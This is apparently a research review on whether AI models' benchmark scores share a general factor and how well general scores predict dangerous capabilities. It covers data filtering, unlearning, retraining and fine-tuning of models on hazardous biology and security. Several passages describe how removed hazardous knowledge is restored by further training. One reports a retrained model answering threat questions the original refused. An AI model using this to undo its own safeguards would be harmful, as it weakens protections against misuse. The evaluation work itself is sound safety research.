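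Hardy and colleagues also ranked the models by the general factor and compared this ranking with the leaderboard's. About 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth were also in the top tenth by the general factor, but only one model was in the top 1% of both rankings. A general factor can therefore be strong across thousands of models and still leave uncertain the order of the best ones, which are the models that evaluators of dangerous capabilities worry about.

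### The groups beneath the general factor

Ilić and Gignac chose their 12 tests to represent four broad human abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. They expected a general factor above four group factors. Fitting that structure gave two of the group factors negative variances, which are impossible and usually mean that the structure is wrong for the data. They settled on a general factor and one smaller factor that combined reading with knowledge.

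The researchers had classed HellaSwag, for example, as a test of fluid reasoning, along with two tests of reasoning about quantities. But it correlated with those two at only 0.45 and 0.58, and with the reading tests at 0.79 to 0.95. Burnell and colleagues had similarly found that HellaSwag fell under comprehension. Categories based on human abilities were therefore a poor guide to which tests the same models would do well on.

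Models specialised in particular subjects much less than people do. Their scores on questions about law, ethics and philosophy correlated at 0.98 with their scores on questions about genetics, clinical medicine and ageing, whereas we would not expect a lawyer's exam results to reveal how much medicine they know. The correlation is presumably so high because most developers train on broad collections of text that cover both subjects. An evaluator could therefore use scores on other subjects to screen ordinary models for knowledge of textbook virology, but not when a developer has deliberately removed or added training material on one subject.

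GSM8K and MATH both test mathematics, but they fell into different groups when Krakauer subtracted the general component from each model's scores. The remaining scores on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, correlated with those on HumanEval, a programming test (0.53). The remaining scores on MATH, which uses competition problems, correlated with those on GPQA Diamond (0.59). Krakauer interprets the first group as carrying out procedures and the second as reasoning in depth.

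Krakauer also takes the negative correlations between the scores left after removing the general component as a sign that models gain one skill at the expense of another, but most of that effect comes from how those scores are calculated. The general component is close to an average of the five tests, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on others. That alone would produce an average correlation of about −0.25 between the remaining scores, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The pairs of tests whose remaining scores still correlate positively are more informative, but they come from only 19 models.

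Epoch's second component, which it calls "Claudiness", groups models by who made them. It gives positive weight to tests of operating a computer and completing office tasks, and negative weight to tests of vision and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, including GPT-5. The component was only just larger than those that random numbers would produce, so a different set of models might not show it. If it is real, it reflects one company's priorities and has no obvious counterpart among the broad human abilities.

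When Hardy and colleagues assigned questions to benchmarks at random, their more flexible structures still fitted well, so even questions from the same benchmark may not depend on one distinct ability. No two of these studies used the same tests or found the same groups, so they are better evidence against the human categories than for any particular replacement.

### Has the general factor weakened?

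Krakauer collected scores for 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks. Only 42% of the possible scores were available, so he concentrated on 19 models that had taken all five of MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge), GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in their scores. The figure fell to 77% when he removed each benchmark's steady improvement over time, so the agreement between tests wasn't only due to newer models being better at everything.

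He then divided the models by release date and repeated the analysis within each period. Four of the tests had enough scores to cover every period, and he could add GPQA Diamond for the middle two.

| Period | Models | First component, four tests | First component, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% | |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 (7 for five tests) | 92% | 92% |
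| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 77% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 64% | |

Krakauer suggests that the general factor was strongest while developers were building larger versions of much the same model, and that it weakened as they began to specialise. Models that reason at length before answering arrived in the last period.

We can learn almost nothing from the fall to 64%, because the last period has only four models. Krakauer tested the two middle periods by shuffling the scores on each benchmark, which destroys any real relationship between the benchmarks. With seven models and four benchmarks, the shuffled scores gave a first component of 64% or more in one run out of twenty. With four models, such results would be even more common. Krakauer acknowledges that he could not apply this test to the last period.

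The fall from 92% to 77% is better supported, with seven models in each period, but it could have happened without abilities becoming less closely related. If the later models were closer together in general ability, the general factor would explain a smaller share of the variation in their scores. With five tests, 92% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.90, and 77% to about 0.71. Roughly halving the spread of general ability, with everything else unchanged, would be enough to cause the whole drop. That is plausible, since the later period lasted only six months and average scores had risen from 59% to 80%, leaving less room for models to differ. Krakauer didn't test whether the difference between the two periods could be due to chance.

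Psychologists have reported a similar pattern in people since the 1920s, called Spearman's law of diminishing returns. The general factor tends to explain less of the variation among high scorers than among low scorers. One interpretation is that weak general ability holds a person back on everything, while able people differ more in what they have chosen to develop. It is unclear whether this also applies to models, because Krakauer compared periods rather than levels of ability, and the later models differed in training and design as well as in average score.

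Haznitrama and colleagues' study of 156 models is a useful check because several of its benchmarks date from 2025. Their single factor explains 75% of the variance, which would be about 77% by principal component analysis. That matches Krakauer's figure after removing the trend over time, but Haznitrama and colleagues' figure still includes some of that trend, so the value among models of the same age may be lower. A large general factor has evidently survived the arrival of reasoning models, though nobody has yet shown whether it is still shrinking.

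### People and models on four axes

The factor analyses above compare models only with other models. A four-axis version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, built in August 2026, puts people and models on the same scales by treating nine groups of people as additional test-takers. The groups include average people, skilled generalists, domain experts, top performers, committees and two groups of high-school students.

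A single axis cannot fit tests on which people and models have opposite strengths. Highly educated people from other fields scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, while the best model scored 94.6%. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, the average test-taker scored 60% and GPT-5 scored 10%. A single-axis version works only if benchmarks like these are left out, and its builders excluded eight that people find easy.

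The four-axis index gives each test-taker four abilities, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has a difficulty d, a score c that guessing would earn, and four positive loadings, a₁ to a₄, which set how much each ability counts:

expected score = c + (1 − c) × σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

The function σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the original index. Take an invented example with two abilities, knowledge and puzzle-solving. A model has 2 for knowledge and −1 for puzzles, and a person has −1 and 2. A four-option science test has loadings of 2 for knowledge and 0.5 for puzzles, and a difficulty of 2. The formula gives the model 86% and the person 29%. For a puzzle test with no guessing, the loadings reversed and a difficulty of 1, the formula gives the model 12% and the person 92%. Two axes can therefore put the model ahead on one test and the person ahead on the other. Four axes also predicted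 scores left out of the fit much better than one axis did.

The builders named the axes after the benchmarks most closely tied to each.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Position of the best models, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 and VPCT (visual puzzles) | Probably above average people, near skilled generalists, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | WMDP, GPQA, FrontierMath | Above every human group |
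| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro (software), Remote Labor Index (freelance work) | Reaching skilled generalists |
| Legacy question answering | BoolQ, OpenBookQA | Below people, but without tests of recent models |

The last comparison is an artefact of old data, because developers had stopped running those easy question sets by mid-2024, when models already scored around 90%. The positions on the other axes predate the models released in autumn 2026.

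WMDP's biology and chemistry questions help define the scientific axis, so weapons-related knowledge groups with ordinary scientific knowledge. This agrees with the finding that WMDP scores follow general capability. The best model scored 87.5% on the biology questions, against 60.5% for people with a doctorate in the field. Every model on this axis since 2023 ranks above every human group, including a committee of experts, which is implausible as a ranking of the ability to do science. The builders conclude that these benchmarks mostly measure breadth of recall. An evaluator should interpret a high position in the same way, and seek other evidence that a model can apply its knowledge.

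The formula also assumes that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. That may be wrong for a dangerous task that needs several skills at once, such as knowing the theory, understanding a beginner's photograph and planning the next step. The builders tried a version in which a test-taker needed every ability, but the calculation did not converge. A compromise between the two versions worked only under heavy constraints and predicted scores less well.

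### How much the assumptions contribute

The table behind the four-axis index is only 6% full, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so little data, many arrangements of abilities and loadings fit equally well. When the builders ran the calculation without further assumptions, different runs produced different sets of axes.

They therefore added an ordering of the human groups. For example, a domain expert must be at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis, and a committee at least as good as one of its members. The runs still disagreed, so the builders added a weaker assumption that each new model in a family, such as Claude Opus, tends to improve on the one before. With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same four axes. When the builders allowed only three axes, the runs disagreed again. The assumptions also improved predictions of left-out scores, so they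 are not arbitrary, but the data alone do not establish that there are four abilities.

Even then, four of the ten runs placed people differently, mainly by putting human groups much lower on the agentic axis. In those runs, models were about to overtake every human group at agentic work but were still below average people in fluid intelligence. Both placements fit the scores equally well. The builders based their main results on the six runs that agreed, although being in the majority is not evidence that those runs are right.

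The human data are also sparse. The nine groups have 52 scores in total, and some groups have only one. On hard mathematics problems, the skilled generalists' score comes from a single computer science student who did not especially like mathematics, and the experts' score comes from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. No domain expert took any of the three puzzle tests that define fluid intelligence, so the claim that experts are ahead of models in that ability depends heavily on the assumption that experts are at least as good as generalists.

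A deeper problem is that the index applies the same difficulty and loadings for each benchmark to people and models. It therefore assumes that a benchmark measures the same abilities in the same way in both (measurement invariance), which a comparison of the structure of human and machine abilities would need to test. Nine groups with a handful of scores each also could not show whether people's abilities divide along these four axes. The index is good evidence that people and models have different profiles, but weak evidence of how far apart they are on any one axis.

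### Different strengths on the same human tests

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues made a related comparison in 2025, using the human hierarchy of abilities as a checklist. Krakauer notes that they defined artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They found that the models of the time had uneven abilities, with strengths in areas that depend on knowledge, such as reading, writing and mathematics, and a severe weakness in storing new long-term memories. This pattern was normal among models, though a person with such knowledge and no ability to form memories would be a rare medical case.

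This doesn't contradict the evidence for a general factor, because factor analysis misses a weakness that every model shares.

Haznitrama and colleagues found similar reversals when they adapted three psychological tests for models. One was Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out which item completes a pattern. People in an earlier study solved 81% of the picture version, while nine volunteers solved 43% of a version made of letters and symbols, with the same number of answer options. GPT-5 did better on the symbol version, solving 54% of it compared with about 28% of the picture version.

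In people, Raven's matrices are a standard measure of fluid reasoning and closely related to the general factor. Across the ten models that Haznitrama and colleagues tested, scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with average scores on other benchmarks. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68, so the result is only suggestive. Still, it is a reason not to assume that the best single test of general ability in people will also be the best in models.

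Another test asked people and models to find tokens hidden in boxes without needlessly reopening boxes. People mostly made mistakes because they forgot which boxes they had opened. When the researchers showed them a record of their moves, their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 out of 1. The models always had such a record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5 scored 0.63 on that version and 0.99 when the researchers also described the boxes in words. Giving a model the same information in another form can therefore remove most of an apparent weakness.

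Haznitrama and colleagues also checked whether the same versions of the tests were hard for models and people. Pairs of people largely agreed on which were hard, with a median rank correlation of 0.79. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest models in the study, matched the human pattern about as closely, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.79. The other eight models had correlations near zero or below. Two models are too few to show that models become more like people as they improve, and on the US medical licensing questions, the ones that were hard for students barely matched those that were hard for models, even in a group that included GPT-5. The ten models are also at least a generation old.

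### Which human patterns carry over

Models' abilities correlate positively with one another, as people's do, and a dominant general factor appears in both. On written tests, this factor is at least as strong in models as in people. An evaluator can reasonably expect a model that does well on many written benchmarks to do well on another ordinary one, as they would with a person.

Models' abilities do not reliably group together as people's do. Researchers who sorted tests by human category found that models' results on common sense grouped with reading, law with medicine, and school arithmetic with programming. Whether a test uses pictures or words can affect a model's performance more than the mental ability the test was designed to measure. An evaluator should therefore test separately whether a model can read a photograph of a cell culture and whether it can diagnose the same culture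 from a written description.

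## Why models' scores rise together, and what separates them

The strong general factor in models' scores could have either of two causes, which lead to different predictions about an untested skill. Epoch AI describes them as a "deep" world and a "contingent" world. In a deep world, one underlying ability determines how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can improve models only by raising it. In a contingent world, models have many separate abilities, and work on one does nothing for the others. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay to develop each ability.

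AI skills have looked separate at some times and linked at others. The program AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of web text, yet they overtook specialised programs on a wide range of language tasks.

### Two worlds with the same scores

Suppose developers release three models in successive years. They train each one in coding, mathematics and biology, but not in a fourth skill. The scores in this example are invented.

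| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Biology | Untrained skill, deep world | Untrained skill, contingent world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Second | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Third | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 10 |

Scores in coding, mathematics and biology correlate perfectly in both worlds, so analyzing them could not show which world we are in. But the third model scores 80 on the untrained skill in one world and 10 in the other.

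Dangerous skills may not stay low in a contingent world, even though nobody sells a model for its skill at making weapons. Developers sell help with finding faults in software and planning experiments, and an attacker could use both. A contingent world is safer only if the dangerous skill also requires something that legitimate customers don't want.

Epoch AI suggests looking for a benchmark that measures something unusual that models have not seen in training, then checking whether scores on it rise with general capability. This is hard because outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Tests on which the best models do badly also attract more attention, which would bias any collection of unusual tests.

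Epoch AI treats the "Claudiness" component in its data as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's hard work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, although Epoch AI accepts that such training could also improve other skills.

### How release dates raise a correlation

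Comparing old models with new ones can produce a high correlation between unrelated skills. Suppose there are three generations of models, with equal numbers in each. Within each generation, scores on two skills are uncorrelated, and each skill's scores have a variance of 1. Developers improve both skills over time, so the generations average 0, 2 and 4 on both.

The overall average is 2, so the generation averages are 2 below it, equal to it and 2 above it. Their variance is (4 + 0 + 4) / 3, or 2.67. Adding the variance within generations gives each skill a total variance of 3.67. The two skills vary together only because the generation averages do, so their covariance is 2.67:

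correlation = 2.67 / 3.67 = 0.73

If the skills correlated at 0.5 within each generation, the pooled correlation would be (2.67 + 0.5) / 3.67, or 0.86. Both pooled figures look high, even though the skills are unrelated within a generation in one case and as closely related as a typical pair of human skills in the other.

An evaluator who relied on the pooled correlation of 0.73 could badly misjudge a new model. Suppose a model from the newest generation scores 3 on the first skill, one point below its generation's average. The pooled data predict a score of 2 + 0.73 × (3 − 2), or 2.73, on the second. The best guess is 4, the average for its generation, because within a generation, scores on the first skill don't help predict scores on the second. If the second skill were dangerous, the evaluator would have underestimated the model's ability at it.

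The result equals Epoch AI's median correlation between benchmarks only because of the numbers chosen for the example. Still, Epoch AI warns that its own correlations have this problem. METR's time horizons, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so it may rank some models differently from other benchmarks. In a shorter note, Epoch AI adds that the spread of release dates helps explain the high correlations for time horizons and FrontierMath, on which current models differ.

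There is little evidence about models of the same age. The scores of Krakauer's seven models released from April to September 2024 still correlated at about 0.71 on average, so release dates probably don't explain the whole general factor. But seven models are too few to estimate how much of it release dates explain.

### Separating size from ability

A model's size can have the same effect as its release date. Researchers measure size by the number of *parameters*, the values that a model learns in training. If larger models are better at everything, scores on different tests will be highly correlated across a mix of large and small models, even if models of the same size have unrelated strengths.

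*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, tested this on 4,395 openly available models, from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. Each had scores on 19 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of objects as they change places. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. The thesis then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict each task's scores from model size alone, and the average correlation between the residuals was 0.48.

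Squaring these correlations shows that a model's rank on one task accounts for about 41% of the variation in its rank on another, but only about 23% after allowing for size. Among models of similar size, a general score is therefore likely to predict an untested skill less well than the published correlations suggest. Even the size-adjusted correlation of 0.48 may be too high, because two models with equal numbers of parameters can have had very different amounts of training.

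The thesis also draws a stronger conclusion, that the general factor is an illusion produced by model size. Ordinary factor analysis of the scores produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. When the analysis included model size and an S-shaped relationship between ability and score, it instead produced two factors of similar importance, which accounted for 41% and 36%, and a smaller one, which accounted for 14%.

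The results don't support that conclusion. An analysis that used the S-shaped relationship but left out size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so changing the curve was enough to split the general factor. Size also explained only about 47% of the variation in the original general factor. And because the new factors were allowed to correlate, they may still share a higher-level general factor.

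The new factors were meant to predict unseen tasks better than principal components do. They had smaller errors on 12 of the 19 tasks when predicting the highest scores, but the average improvement was well within what chance could produce. The thesis says that its methods cannot show what causes models' abilities.

A link between scores and model size also doesn't count against the deep world. If building a larger model improves every skill, size is one way of raising the underlying ability. The link suggests that a general score should predict an untested skill better when a developer builds a larger version of the same model on the same data than when two developers build models of equal size on different data.

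### Taking hazardous knowledge out of the training data

Researchers can learn more by changing one skill and measuring what happens to the others. Removing one skill would always damage the rest in a deep world, but would hardly change them in a contingent world.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models had the same design, but some learned from text filtered to remove hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list of warning words, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

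The researchers tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on the original questions, so they dropped any that other models could guess from the answer options alone. In a second test, the model rated each answer without seeing the others. Random guessing would score about 25% on either test.

| Test | Unfiltered model | Strictly filtered model |
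|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% |
| Hazardous biology, answers rated separately | 36.34% | 24.44% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% |

Filtering removed all measurable hazardous knowledge on the harder version of the test, while the general average fell by about half a point. An evaluator who predicted hazardous knowledge from the general average would have expected almost no change. With a milder filter, the general average rose to 57.88%. Nearly all of that rise came from one reading test, so differences of a point or two probably mean little.

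Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in the subjects they wanted to keep. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they filtered whole documents instead, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth.

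The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, which suggests that a general score could be more misleading about a filtered subject for larger models. But the largest model in the study was tiny by 2026 standards, and nobody has published a similar comparison for the strongest models.

Both studies are evidence against the deep world for specialised knowledge, but they don't show that reasoning is equally separable. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models did well on the hazardous questions. They had lost the facts but not the ability to use them. The researchers note that people who could find such a passage for the model could also read it themselves, which limits the uplift. A beginner might still gain a lot from having the model explain it.

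Only reducing the amount of relevant text may achieve much less. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data and filtered out some hazardous material when it trained gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. On biology tests, gpt-oss still did about as well as o4-mini, an OpenAI model with similar general scores whose biology data had not been halved, so the general score was a good guide to biology performance in this case. An evaluator therefore needs to know how much a developer removed, as well as whether it filtered the data.

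Statistical methods for filling in missing scores would struggle with a thoroughly filtered model. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) uses two underlying dimensions to predict missing entries in an 84 × 133 table of published results. Its method cannot reliably predict the scores of a model whose pattern of strengths has no close match in the table, and a model that had lost one subject through filtering but kept the rest could easily be such a case. The paper suggests adding information about each model's training data, design and size, which might help an evaluator anticipate the gap before testing.

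### Unlearning, and how long removal lasts

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model, which is called *unlearning*. The immediate results can look better than those of filtering. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's internal signals while it runs. The method cut the score on WMDP's computer-security questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, while the score on MMLU, the broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.90% to 58.05%.

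Other methods do much more damage. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) finds that two older methods bring scores on hazardous knowledge close to guessing but also reduce MMLU scores substantially. The skills may depend on each other, or the methods may be crude. Newer methods do less damage, so crude methods explain at least part of the MMLU drop.

It is also unclear what knowledge these methods remove. Researchers usually have a model unlearn a collection of hazardous papers, then test it on WMDP. *SHRED* (2026) found that at least one long word from the correct answer appeared somewhere in those papers for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the computer-security questions, and many of the matches were coincidental. A method that lowers the computer-security score to chance has therefore probably suppressed more than the contents of the papers.

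Unlearning is usually easy to reverse. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) removed biology knowledge from small models trained on Wikipedia, then retrained them on biology until they predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model.

| How the researchers removed biology | Biology text needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
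| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environmental science | 92 million tokens |
| Confining biology to one part of the model, then deleting that part | 92 million tokens |

Filtering out the neighbouring subjects added only 7 million tokens and left the model without a lot of harmless knowledge. Confining biology to one part of the model worked equally well and preserved more knowledge of those subjects, but general training needed about 6% more computation.

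O'Brien and colleagues report a similar advantage for filtering. Their filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid one of those added safeguards but did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of hazardous biology. The researchers concede that 10,000 steps is not much for someone with the computers and expertise, but they think collecting suitable text might be the greater obstacle.

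Suppressing a subject during training may have a longer-lasting effect than filtering alone. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical text and also trained the model to predict such text badly. To catch up with an unfiltered model, their 1-billion-parameter model needed over 20 times as much medical text as a model trained with filtering alone.

How durable the removal of hazardous knowledge is affects what a low hazardous score can rule out. If a developer has used unlearning, the general score may predict what the model could do after retraining better than the hazardous score does. If the developer filtered the training data thoroughly, the hazardous score is stronger evidence. In either case, evaluators of an open-weight model should retrain it before concluding that it lacks a dangerous skill.

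### Training a model in a dangerous skill

The opposite intervention is to train a model in one hazardous field and see how far its scores rise above what its general ability would suggest. Wallace and colleagues did this with gpt-oss before OpenAI released it, using the company's training methods. They trained one version for biology and another for computer security, and released neither.

The biology version improved substantially on several tests, but some of the improvement did not come from new ability. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version answered and beat the approximate expert baseline of 20%. Searching the web also helped. The retrained version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for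 that. It beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of the company's four biology tests and did worse on the other three.

Training in computer security helped very little. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and no version could break into the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues found that most failures had little to do with security. The model managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon.

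These results fit the deep world better than the filtering studies do. A lack of general skill seems to have limited the model in security, and narrow training did not make up for it. OpenAI's advisory group concluded that neither retrained version reached the company's High risk level (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025). An evaluator might therefore use a general score as a rough guide to how much an attacker could quickly gain from specialised training.

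That inference rests on one model from August 2025. The model already had extensive general training, so it may have had less to gain than a less trained model. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that their training data were limited and that restoring the filtered documents might have helped. Much more capable models have appeared since, and one that no longer makes those general mistakes could gain far more from security training.

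Practice can also reveal ability that a first test misses. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), models ranked noticeably differently on two sets of mathematics problems. After each model had practised that kind of task, the two rankings agreed much more closely, so some of the differences between models evidently came from how familiar they were with the task. A general score may therefore predict what a model can do after practice better than what it does on its first attempt, and an attacker with the model's weights could give it that practice. But both tests were of mathematics, so the result doesn't show that practice would make rankings in mathematics and virology agree more closely.

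### Models of DNA and proteins

Developers also filter the training data for some biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The data for the DNA model Evo 2 exclude viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants (*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, 2026). The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

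Filtering seems to have been much less durable for Evo 2 than for language models. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes tests in which researchers trained Evo 2 on relatives of the excluded viruses. Within 50 steps, the model could predict the excluded kind of sequence about as well as harmless sequences from its original training. O'Brien and colleagues' language models had resisted 10,000 steps of further training, although the two studies measured different things.

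The researchers also found, without retraining Evo 2, that its internal signals contained information about how mutations affect viruses. Predictions based on these signals were about as good as those from an unfiltered protein model. This may be because viruses share many regularities with sequences that remained in the data. By contrast, a fact from a virology paper may appear in only a few documents, so a filter can remove it more completely.

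If that is right, an evaluator cannot conclude that a sequence model lacks an ability just because its developer excluded the most relevant data. A language model's general score wouldn't help either, since it measures different skills. The evaluator would have to test the sequence model directly, both before and after some further training.

But the recovered ability was weak. Wei and colleagues report a correlation of only about 0.2 between Evo 2's predictions and the real effects of mutations, which they consider far too low for reliable misuse. Their data on disease severity came only from influenza A. No one knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so these tests can't show how much ability the filter removed.

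## How large the errors are and which way they run

A model's other scores predict a hazardous skill only approximately, even when the developer has neither removed the subject from the training data nor added extra training in it. If we know how strongly scores on a proxy task correlate with the hazardous skill, we can calculate how likely a model with a given proxy score is to be dangerous. But a new frontier model may not meet the assumptions behind that calculation, and several other causes of error push the estimate in one direction.

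### From a correlation to a probability

The calculation uses standardised scores. The average model scores 0, and a score of 1 is one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above average. For a proxy and a target that correlate at r:

expected target score = r × proxy score

standard deviation of the residual = √(1 − r²)

Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. At that correlation, the residual standard deviation is √(1 − 0.53), or about 0.68 of the target's standard deviation, so the proxy score reduces our uncertainty about the target by only about a third.

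Suppose a model is dangerous if its target score is at least 2, meaning two standard deviations above average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of models are dangerous. A model with an average proxy score has an expected target score of 0, so it is dangerous only if its residual is at least 2. That is 2.9 times the residual's standard deviation, and the chance of a residual that large is about 0.2%. A model 1.5 standard deviations above average on the proxy has an expected target score of 0.73 × 1.5, or about 1.1. It is dangerous if its residual is at least 0.9, and the chance of that is about 9%.

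The table below also includes a correlation of 0.43, which is typical between people's scores on different cognitive tests. The website Clearer Thinking gave people 62 such tests and found an average correlation of 0.41 between them.

| Proxy score | Chance of danger at r = 0.43 | Chance of danger at r = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| 1.5 | 7% | 9% |
| 2 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 22% | 61% |

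At the higher correlation, an average score is fairly reassuring, but the remaining 0.2% chance that the model is dangerous is still twice the level at which restricting a model was the better choice in the earlier false rule-out example. A high score is harder to interpret, because even a model three standard deviations above average on the proxy has about a 40% chance of being harmless.

The estimate also depends on the threshold at which the capability becomes dangerous. If that threshold were 1 standard deviation above average instead of 2, the chance that the model with a proxy score of 1.5 exceeds it would rise from 9% to 56%. An evaluator who has never tested models on the dangerous task could easily misplace the threshold by that much.

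### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that scores follow a bell curve, that the evaluator knows r, and that the new model comes from the same population as the models used to estimate r.

The assumption of a bell curve matters most at the extremes, where the dangerous models are. Other distributions with the same average and standard deviation can have up to 20% of models more than 2 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.3% for a bell curve. The shape also depends on the scale. Epoch AI notes that its index isn't linearly related to benchmark accuracy, so models could form a bell curve on one scale and a lopsided distribution on the other.

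When no model has attempted a task, evaluators must estimate the correlation r from harmless tests, where it varies widely. Epoch AI found correlations of 0.46 to 0.96 between its general index and individual benchmarks, and even these are probably too high, because Epoch calculates the index from the same benchmarks. For a model 3 standard deviations above average, the chance of danger is 24% at a correlation of 0.46 and over 99% at 0.96. Some pairs of benchmarks in Epoch's analysis may have shared as few as five models, and with a sample that small, an observed correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.98.

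Of the assumptions, a frontier model is most likely to break the third, because developers build it to be better than its predecessors. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, measured how much this matters on 19 benchmarks. They gave each new model 50 questions from a benchmark and estimated its score on the whole benchmark in two ways. The simpler way was to average its scores on the 50 questions. The other used a regression, fitted to older models' results, that related scores on those questions to scores on the rest.

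| Models to predict | Average error, simple average | Average error, regression |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn at random from the same set as the older models | 4.8 points | 2.9 points |
| Top 30%, predicted from the bottom 50% | 4.6 points | 13.6 points |

The regression predicted better than the simple average for models like those it was fitted to, but much worse for stronger models. With 200 questions instead of 50, its error for stronger models fell only to 11.1 points, while the simple average's error fell to 2.0. These predictions were also easier than an evaluator's, because the 50 questions came from the same test whose score the researchers wanted to predict. An evaluator of a dangerous capability usually can't ask even 50 questions that test it directly.

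The relationship between two skills can also vary between developers and over time. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) found both kinds of variation when it compared scores on software faults and graduate-level science for 34 models from ten developers. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.72, but DeepSeek's models went from relatively strong at reasoning to relatively strong at coding, so a correlation estimated from its earlier models would have been a poor guide to its later ones.

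*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* hid half of each model's published scores on ordinary benchmarks and predicted them from the other half and from other models' results. The median error was 4.6 points, but some errors were much larger. The typical error for the least predictable model was about 40 times that for the most predictable.

The paper also tested predictions for 27 new releases, using only data on models that were already out. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score for the new model, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These figures overstate the improvement because they count the known scores as predictions with no error. If ten of a model's 25 scores are known, the median of all 25 errors is the third smallest of the 15 real errors, so 12 of the 15 real predictions have errors larger than the median.

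Removing benchmarks that correlated closely with the target made the prediction errors larger, but removing every other benchmark on the target's topic made no detectable difference. A measured correlation is therefore a better reason to trust a proxy task than a shared topic. Evaluators can't measure that correlation when the target is untested, although they do know its topic.

### Tasks that need every skill at once

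In the earlier example of a ten-step project, a 90% chance of success at each step gave a 35% chance of finishing. That assumes the failures are independent, so getting one step right doesn't affect the odds of getting the next one right. All the cases below have an average success rate of 90% per step.

| How the failures occur | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| Independently at each step | 35% |
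| One attempt in 20 fails completely because of a shared misunderstanding, and the other failures are independent | 55% |
| All in the same attempts | 90% |
| All at one step, which the model never gets right | 0% |

If failures coincide, an evaluator who multiplies together the chances of success on the ten steps will badly underestimate the danger. A strong general factor makes coinciding failures likely across models, because a model that can do one difficult step can probably do the others. But if the model can't do one essential step, an evaluator who relies on an average success rate of 90% across the steps will overestimate the danger.

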